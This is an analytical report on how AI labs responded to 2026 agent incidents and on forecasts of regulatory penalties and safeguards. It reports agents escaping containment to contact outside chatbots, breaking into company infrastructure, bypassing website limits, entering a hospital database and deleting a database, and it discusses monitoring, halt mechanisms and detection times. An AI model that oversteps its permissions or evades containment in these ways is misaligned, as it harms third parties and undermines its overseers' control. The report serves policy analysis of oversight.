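The best evidence about OpenAI's controls comes from a failure on 20 September, a month after the company announced tighter containment. An agent working on a training task sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff stopped the work after about two and a half hours.

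Containment had failed, and although monitoring had worked, people responded slowly. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and blocked the route at two independent layers.

OpenAI then addressed the slow response with Control Room, which its *Safety* page dates to 9 November. Staff can use it to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The halt acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher has not built a stop function into a program. Frontier research models also stop if Control Room fails.

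With an automatic halt, the September agent would have run for at most 16 minutes after its first message instead of more than two hours. Nearly all of that time would be detection, so reducing the 35 seconds to zero, as OpenAI intends, would save little time compared with faster detection. Even a perfect halt would be too late for some failures, since PocketOS's agent deleted a database in nine seconds. OpenAI has to rely on containment and permission limits for those.

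OpenAI could reach level 3 by rerunning the September task many times, with variations, in a copy of the training environment. It would also have to publish how often an agent got out and how quickly the system stopped it. Because the details of each attempt would help attackers, it could withhold them from the public and let METR or Redwood Research check them. Both have already investigated one of OpenAI's incidents.

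#### Documents and deadlines

OpenAI's safety documentation is at an earlier stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, an OpenAI paper, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and its guidelines for what they should contain are only a first draft. A good safety case would include test results, so it could eventually support a level 3 grade.

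The disclosure policy has a large exception. OpenAI promises to publish an incident within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases that involve third parties go on a slower track, so the fixed deadlines apply mainly to incidents in which nobody outside OpenAI needs a warning. The Medicare breach was a complex third-party case. If the 12-business-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to publish by 28 August, 13 days before it contacted Services Australia.

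Three weeks later, Kwon promised the Australian committee immediate reporting, which would close that gap if it covers everyone whose systems an agent has entered. After the next breach, the victim could test the promise by asking OpenAI when it found out and comparing that with when it called.

#### Controls that stop at the laboratory door

Anthropic responded more simply, by cutting live web access for internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). An agent without web access cannot submit a form on a police or health website, so the suspension is a strong control while it lasts. But it does not cover employees' ordinary use of Claude, where Anthropic also found unintended actions. The suspension also makes tests of web-browsing agents less realistic, so Anthropic has a reason to restore access eventually.

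OpenAI's offline training has a similar limit, because once employees start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk, and from then on relies on filters, monitoring and tests of the model's behaviour. Employees who use its coding agent must by default also use a tool that checks potentially dangerous actions and sends them back to the user.

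Customers' agents also need internet access, often to do the job the customer bought them for. The strongest new controls therefore protect outsiders from the labs' experiments but do much less to protect them from the same models run by thousands of deployers. For example, offline training at OpenAI would not stop a retailer's agent from entering a hospital database.

### Why the labs acted

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's August changes to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest category of cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework. A company would probably give safety reasons whatever its real motive, so the statement alone is weak evidence of why OpenAI made the changes. But OpenAI's actions are consistent with the reasons it gave. Holding back its largest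 training run delayed its own products, and a lab that only wanted to satisfy officials could have started with paperwork.

The incident also gave OpenAI a selfish reason to improve containment. Its models had broken into its own infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's, and a service its researchers used had become unstable and stopped. A lab suffers that sort of damage even if no authority or customer ever finds out.

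A lab can respond to an accident exactly as it would to a larger fine. The July incident left the penalty unchanged but must have raised OpenAI's estimate of the chance of an incident without the safeguard. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that models had become capable faster than the company expected and that its security controls had been inadequate. In the economic analysis, the imaginary lab also bought its safeguard once incidents became three times as likely, provided that documents earned no discount.

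Many security experts think basic controls would have prevented many of these incidents. If they are right, the laws in force in early 2026 had not led OpenAI to adopt some fairly cheap safeguards. This is the clearest evidence from the episode against relying on the mere existence of penalties. It is weaker evidence about the effect of imposing penalties, because no authority had yet imposed one for a failure of this kind.

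Fear of enforcement may still have contributed to the changes OpenAI announced in August. The FTC opened its investigation sometime that summer, and the EU's AI Office gained its powers 16 days before the announcement. OpenAI would have known that officials were likely to ask what it had done since July. Publicity explains the changes at least as well, since the breach of a well-known company was major news and OpenAI needed something to tell its customers.

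Anthropic's timing fits outside pressure better. It reported the attacks on three organisations on 30 July but did not suspend live internet access for all of its internal evaluations until October, after the FTC had confirmed its investigation and three days after the Australian hearing. It was also about to sell shares, which gave it good reason to disclose its problems before investors found them. But Anthropic had just discovered more incidents, and those might have been enough to make it act. Nobody outside the company can say which of these four possible reasons mattered most.

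Official attention had its most visible effect on reporting. Kwon described OpenAI's new approach to lawmakers who were asking why the company had taken so long to report the breach. Customers applied no comparable pressure, because Services Australia was not a customer for the agent that broke into its portal. But OpenAI had started to change its disclosure policy in September, before the hearing, and Chen presented that change as voluntary. The Australian inquiry had no power to fine OpenAI, but it probably got a stronger and more specific promise by making an executive answer in public for the 83-day delay.

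## Turning the evidence into a forecast

By early December 2026, no authority had penalised a lab for something its agent did, so a forecaster has to use other cases to estimate how often such penalties lead to working safeguards. The first step is to choose a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a starting probability. That probability is the base rate, or how often the outcome occurred in the set. The forecaster then adjusts it for whatever makes the present case unusual.

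### Choosing comparable cases

The choice of reference class can change a forecast substantially. For example, a forecaster might estimate how likely a European data protection case against a lab is to end in a fine by looking at past cases. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) calculates that 1.3% of cases before EU authorities ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023. The figure was 0.26% in Ireland, which supervises OpenAI and many other American technology companies.

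Most of those cases began as complaints, and many never led to a full investigation. ICCL's *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023) reports that the Irish regulator closed 83% of cross-border complaints by "amicable resolution". But Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* reports that the regulator finished four large-scale inquiries in 2025 and that all four ended in a fine.

A full investigation of a lab that has admitted an incident is most like those four inquiries, but a base rate of 100% is too high because it leaves out inquiries that never finish. Across the EU, lead authorities had issued 1,436 draft decisions in cross-border cases by November 2023 but only 990 final ones, according to the EDPB (2023), which coordinates them.

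### How long cases take and how much companies pay

Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes a list of its fines. The inquiry numbers appear to contain the year and month each inquiry began, which gives approximate durations for the inquiries behind ten decisions about large technology companies.

| Company | Apparent start | Decision | Months | Fine | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
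| Twitter | January 2019 | December 2020 | 23 | €450,000 | Collected |
| WhatsApp | December 2018 | August 2021 | 32 | €225 million | Under appeal |
| Facebook | November 2018 | March 2022 | 40 | €17 million | Collected |
| Instagram | July 2020 | September 2022 | 26 | €405 million | Under appeal |
| Meta, leaked dataset | April 2021 | November 2022 | 19 | €265 million | Under appeal |
| Facebook and Instagram | May 2018 | December 2022 | 55 | €390 million | Under appeal |
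| WhatsApp | May 2018 | January 2023 | 56 | €5.5 million | Under appeal |
| Meta | August 2020 | May 2023 | 33 | €1.2 billion | Under appeal |
| Meta | October 2018 | December 2024 | 74 | €251 million | Under appeal |
| TikTok | September 2021 | April 2025 | 43 | €530 million | Under appeal |

The median inquiry took about three years, and only two of the ten finished within two years. Future cases may be faster. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Agrees on GDPR Cross-Border Enforcement Reform* describes new rules that give authorities 15 months to complete a complex cross-border case, with one possible extension.

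Ireland has imposed fines of €4.04 billion and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. Of the €530 million it imposed in 2025, it had collected €125,000 by the following January, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). Under Irish law, a fine isn't payable until a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection, so the companies are not necessarily refusing to pay. Every Irish fine above €17 million was still under appeal in April 2026.

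Even a failed appeal can delay payment for years. Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million in 2021. A court upheld the fine in March 2025, but DLA Piper (2026) reported that Amazon was considering a further appeal. In Italy, a court overturned OpenAI's €15 million fine on the first appeal.

Some fines shrink before the authority imposes them. In July 2019, Britain's data protection authority said it intended to fine British Airways £183 million and the hotel group Marriott £99 million for data breaches. In October 2020, it fined them £20 million and £18.4 million, cuts of 89% and 81%. The pandemic accounted for only £4 million of each reduction. Even the reduced fines were far larger than most. *The GDPR* (Hilliard, 2020) found 311 fines in the law's first 22 months, with a median of €11,380 in 2019.

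Delay weakens a fine as a deterrent. If the imaginary lab from the economic analysis pays its $1.2 billion fine seven years after the incident, and can earn 10% a year on the money until then, the fine is equivalent to paying about $616 million at the time of the incident. The value of the safeguard then falls from $21.6 million a year to $11 million. A suspension, by contrast, costs the lab money from the first day.

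The FTC's largest privacy and security cases were somewhat faster than Ireland's. Facebook settled 16 months after the agency confirmed its investigation in March 2018. The credit bureau Equifax settled 22 months after disclosing its 2017 data breach, and Twitter settled about 31 months after admitting that it had used security phone numbers for advertising. If the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic took as long, counting from the October 2026 demands, it would end in February 2028, August 2028 or May 2029.

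These three cases all ended in orders, so they can't show how often an investigation ends without one. The FTC also demanded information from OpenAI in July 2023 but had filed no complaint a year later, according to the result of Good Judgment Open's *When will the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) file a civil complaint* (2023).

The best comparison for the AI Act is probably the EU's Digital Services Act, because the European Commission enforces both. The Commission issued its first fine under that law in December 2025, charging X €120 million two years after it opened the case and 27 months after the rules began to apply to the largest platforms. For AI labs, 27 months from August 2026, when the Commission gained its powers over them, would end in November 2028. A settlement can be much quicker. The Commission opened a case over a TikTok rewards programme, and 105 days later TikTok made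 a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU.

### What forecasters have published

Few published forecasts concern penalties for agents, and their wording matters more than their probabilities. Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action*, a play-money market on official action against a frontier lab in 2026, stood at 63% in May 2026. A formal information request that an authority announces publicly is enough for a "yes", even if no penalty follows.

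Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The Commission has since confirmed that it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. The prediction market should therefore resolve "yes", although no lab has had to pay anything or change an agent.

The Manifold market *Will a G7 data authority fine a major AI agent provider* is closer to the subject. It resolves yes only if such an authority issues a fine of more than $100 million for "autonomous agent privacy violations" by the end of 2026. The market probability was 26% in May, after very little trading. Given how long such cases take, 1% would have been more reasonable.

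Other markets concern stronger sanctions:

- Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another Anthropic AI model in 2026?* showed a Polymarket price of 31 cents in early July. The contract pays $1 if the event happens, so the price implies a probability of about 31%.
- Orrery's *OpenAI criminally charged in the US in 2026?* showed 27 cents in August, but the market had only $86 of liquidity, so a single small bet could have moved the price.
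- Manifold's *Will the FTC force OpenAI to delete any mainline GPT models*, with a deadline at the end of 2025, stood at 7% that July. A version covering any US institution until the end of 2026 stood at 13% in December 2025.
- Metaculus' *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay* (2025) gave a 15.5% chance of a payment of at least $100 million over AI training data before 2026. Anthropic had already agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, so forecasters apparently did not expect a settlement to count.

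Informed observers can also misjudge how a court will rule. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* predicted that the company would probably win on appeal. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although a California court had found a parallel one unconstitutional.

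### From an open case to a working safeguard

Several steps have to happen before enforcement produces a safeguard that outsiders know works. The chance that all of them happen is the product of each step's probability given the earlier steps. The figures below are judgements for the period to the end of 2028 and cover every frontier lab and any public authority.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
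|---|---|---|
| An authority opens formal proceedings or files a complaint over an agent's actions | 90% | 90% |
| The case ends in a penalty, a binding order or a suspension | 65% | 59% |
| The terms require a runtime safeguard | 55% | 32% |
| An outside body tests the safeguard and publishes the result | 35% | 11% |
| The safeguard passes, and passes again after the next major model change | 60% | 7% |

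The 59% in the second row combines the chances that several authorities will act. The FTC has perhaps a 35% chance of obtaining an order, because two of the three past cases were short enough to fit before the deadline and about half of such investigations might lead to an order. The European Commission also has about a 35% chance of imposing a fine or accepting binding commitments, and all other authorities together have a 25% chance of acting. If these chances were independent, the probability that at least one authority acts would be 68%. The forecast is lower because the cases depend on the same incidents and evidence, so a weak case for one authority is probably a weak case for another.

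For the third row, nobody appears to have published data on how often FTC orders name technical controls. The orders against Facebook in 2020, Twitter in 2022, Rite Aid in 2023, and GoDaddy and Disney in 2025 each included at least one requirement for a running system. But most of the agency's AI cases concerned advertising. If an order about unfair security practices has an 85% chance of naming a runtime control, an order about deceptive claims has a 15% chance, and the two kinds of case are equally likely, the overall chance is 50%. European commitments are somewhat more likely to include a control, because a lab would offer them specifically to reduce a risk.

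The fourth step has the weakest evidence. None of the chatbot, cookie or age-check cases required a company to pass a published test, and NHTSA has not published a conclusion about Tesla's remedy after more than two years.

Small errors in these figures compound. Raising each of the last four probabilities by ten percentage points would make the final result 14%, and lowering each by ten points would make it 3%. Breaking a forecast into many steps can also make almost anything look unlikely, because the forecaster forgets other routes to the same result. Here, a lab could publish a convincing test without being ordered to, either to end an investigation or to win customers.

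### Comparing a fine, an order and a suspension

Each estimate below is the chance that a lab reaches level 3 on the four-level scale within two years of formal action. The lab may run the test itself, whereas the chain above required an outside body to run it.

None of the seven products tested before and after official pressure reached level 3, and neither did Tesla, Cruise or Waymo. Zero successes in ten cases doesn't mean that the chance is zero. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates it as

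(successes + 1) / (cases + 2) = 1/12, or about 8%

This estimate is probably too low for AI labs. A lab can repeat an agent's task thousands of times at little cost, and OpenAI already runs such tests on its containment. A reasonable guess is that, without any formal action, a lab has a 20% chance of reaching level 3 for a particular failure.

| Formal action | Level 0 or 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Percentage points added to level 3 |
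|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20% | – |
| One-off fine | 45% | 32% | 23% | 3 |
| Order that names a runtime safeguard | 15% | 40% | 45% | 25 |
| Suspension | 10% | 55% | 35% | 15 |

The figure for a one-off fine is low because a lab may pay years later, pay less than the authority first announced, or get the fine reduced by producing documents. A noyb survey of data protection professionals gives some reason to raise the figure. In the survey, 67.4% said a fine on their own company would influence decision-makers to comply more, and 61.5% said the same about fines on other organisations. But the added compliance may be more paperwork, and respondents may overstate the effect because their own jobs become more important when companies fear fines.

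The estimate for an order depends mostly on whether the order requires a published test. The lab might have a 75% chance of reaching level 3 if a test is required, but only 25% if it isn't, because the lab could install the control without publishing evidence that it works. If 40% of such orders required a published test, the average chance would be 45%.

A suspension produces visible changes fastest, but authorities have usually lifted suspensions after receiving assurances. If a quarter of authorities required a test first, and this raised the chance of level 3 from 25% to 65% in those cases, the average chance across all suspensions would be 35%. Both calculations imply that adding a test to an ordinary order would raise the chance of level 3 more than a suspension without a test would.

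These estimates could easily be wrong by half. An order that names a safeguard might add 10 percentage points or 40. The ranking is more reliable, particularly the gap between a specific order and a one-off fine.

### Six questions to the end of 2028

A forecast needs a clear rule for deciding whether it came true. A trader on Manifold asked which Chinese companies would count as frontier labs, and the answer could have changed the result. In the questions below, "labs" means OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and their subsidiaries. All the probabilities are judgements.

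| Question | Deadline | Probability | What counts as "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the European Commission open formal AI Act proceedings against a lab over an agent's unauthorised actions? | 31 December 2027 | 85% | A Commission announcement or published decision. Information requests don't count. |
| Will the Commission fine a lab under the AI Act? | 31 December 2028 | 30% | A fining decision for any breach, even if the lab appeals. |
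| Will an FTC order against a lab name a runtime control for agents? | 31 December 2028 | 18% | A final order, or a settlement approved by a court, that requires a permission limit, live monitoring, containment or an automatic halt. A "reasonable programme" doesn't count. |
| Will a lab pay a penalty under California's, New York's or Illinois's frontier AI law? | 31 December 2028 | 35% | A court judgment, or a settlement announced by the state's Attorney General, that includes a payment. |
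| Will an authority suspend a lab's agent for acting without authorisation? | 31 December 2028 | 30% | An order by a public authority in any country that keeps the agent out of use for at least seven days. A lab's voluntary pause doesn't count. |
| Will an outside body publish a test of a runtime safeguard that formal action required of a lab? | 31 December 2028 | 11% | A published method and result. A failed test counts. |

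The 30% chance of an AI Act fine is the 85% chance of proceedings multiplied by a 35% chance that they lead to a fine in time. The Commission can fine a lab up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher, for failing to comply with an information request, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That case would be much easier to prove than one about containment. But the article also compares the act's commitments procedure with EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation without a formal finding against them. A lab would probably prefer that to a fine.

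A 15% chance of a penalty in each of three states would give a 39% chance of at least one penalty under the state laws. The estimate is slightly lower because federal action could block those laws.

The suspension forecast starts from three episodes in which governments blocked a lab's chatbot: ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, DeepSeek in Italy in 2025, and Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia in 2026. That is about 0.8 a year. If a quarter of future blocks concerned an agent's unauthorised actions, there would be about 0.4 such blocks expected by the end of 2028, and a 33% chance of at least one (1 − e^−0.4). Businesses that depend on an agent would object to losing it, which is a reason to forecast slightly less than 33%.

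The Brier score measures how accurate these forecasts are. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does. Six questions are too few to show whether the forecaster is generally reliable, especially since one settlement with OpenAI could decide two or three of them.

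### Reasons the estimates could be wrong

Every base rate is doubtful because there are so few labs that one which fights or settles could make the estimates badly wrong. Ireland's record comes mostly from one company, Meta, which has the money and the motive to fight for years. A lab preparing to sell shares might settle quickly to remove the uncertainty, or it might fight harder because its first order would set the pattern for the industry.

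American policy toward AI companies has already changed direction once. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of earlier FTC investigations and orders to ensure that none would "unduly burden AI innovation", according to White & Case's *Eyes on AI*. In September 2026, the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Curi reports that by mid-October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chairman co-chairs, had announced that all AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately.

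The FTC estimate isn't higher mainly because a second reversal could come just as quickly. The states are under less federal control. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users about its chatbot's safety. But the FTC has proposed a theory under which federal law would override some state AI rules. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) notes that no court has tested the theory.

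European enforcement also depends partly on Washington. Fortune (2026) reports that earlier EU fines on American technology companies irritated President Trump, and the Commission might accept commitments rather than risk another dispute. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging EU leaders to use every step available, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, so pressure on the labs may grow in the United States too.

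AI agents may change faster than cases are decided. A three-year inquiry that began in January 2027 would end in 2030, when the agent that caused the incident will be long out of use, so a control named in the decision might apply to a system that no longer exists. But faster progress could also produce a much worse incident, and governments would not wait three years to respond to an agent that shut down hospitals. All six probabilities are based on the assumption that incidents in the next two years will resemble those of 2026, and they are too low if the incidents are far worse.

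The main objection to the estimated effects is that labs already want some of these controls. OpenAI built its 35-second halt without an order. It could accept an FTC order that required a halt within five minutes, and the third question would resolve "yes" even though nothing had changed. Labs' willingness to accept such terms makes a named control more likely but reduces its effect. The 25-point estimate for a specific order is based on the assumption that about half of such orders require something the lab wouldn't have done anyway. If nearly all of them described existing practice, the effect could fall below ten points.

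### Early signs

The Commission now seems likely to open proceedings, so an opening should change the forecast only moderately. A long delay would be more informative. These events should move the estimates by roughly the following amounts:

- If the Commission opens proceedings by the end of January 2027, the chance of an AI Act fine rises from 30% to 38%. If it has opened none by the end of June, the chance falls to 12%. If it accepts binding commitments from the lab under investigation, the chance falls to 10%.
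- If the FTC files a complaint alleging unfair security practices, the chance of an order naming a runtime control rises from 18% to 60%. If the complaint concerns only advertising claims, it falls to 10%. Silence until March 2028 would reduce it to 6%.
- If California sues a lab under SB 53, the chance of a state penalty rises from 35% to 65%. If Congress or a court blocks the state laws, it falls to 10%.
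- If an agent disrupts a hospital, a bank or a public service for more than a day, the chance of a suspension rises from 30% to 45%.
- If the first order to require a runtime safeguard also requires a published outside test, the chance of such a test by the end of 2028 rises from 11% to about 50%. If the order leaves testing to the lab, the chance falls to 4%.

If OpenAI or Anthropic published repeated tests of its containment before any authority took formal action, that would change the estimated effect of enforcement more than the estimated likelihood of enforcement. The estimated 20% chance of reaching level 3 without enforcement would be too low. If that chance were 40%, a specific order might raise it by only 15 percentage points.
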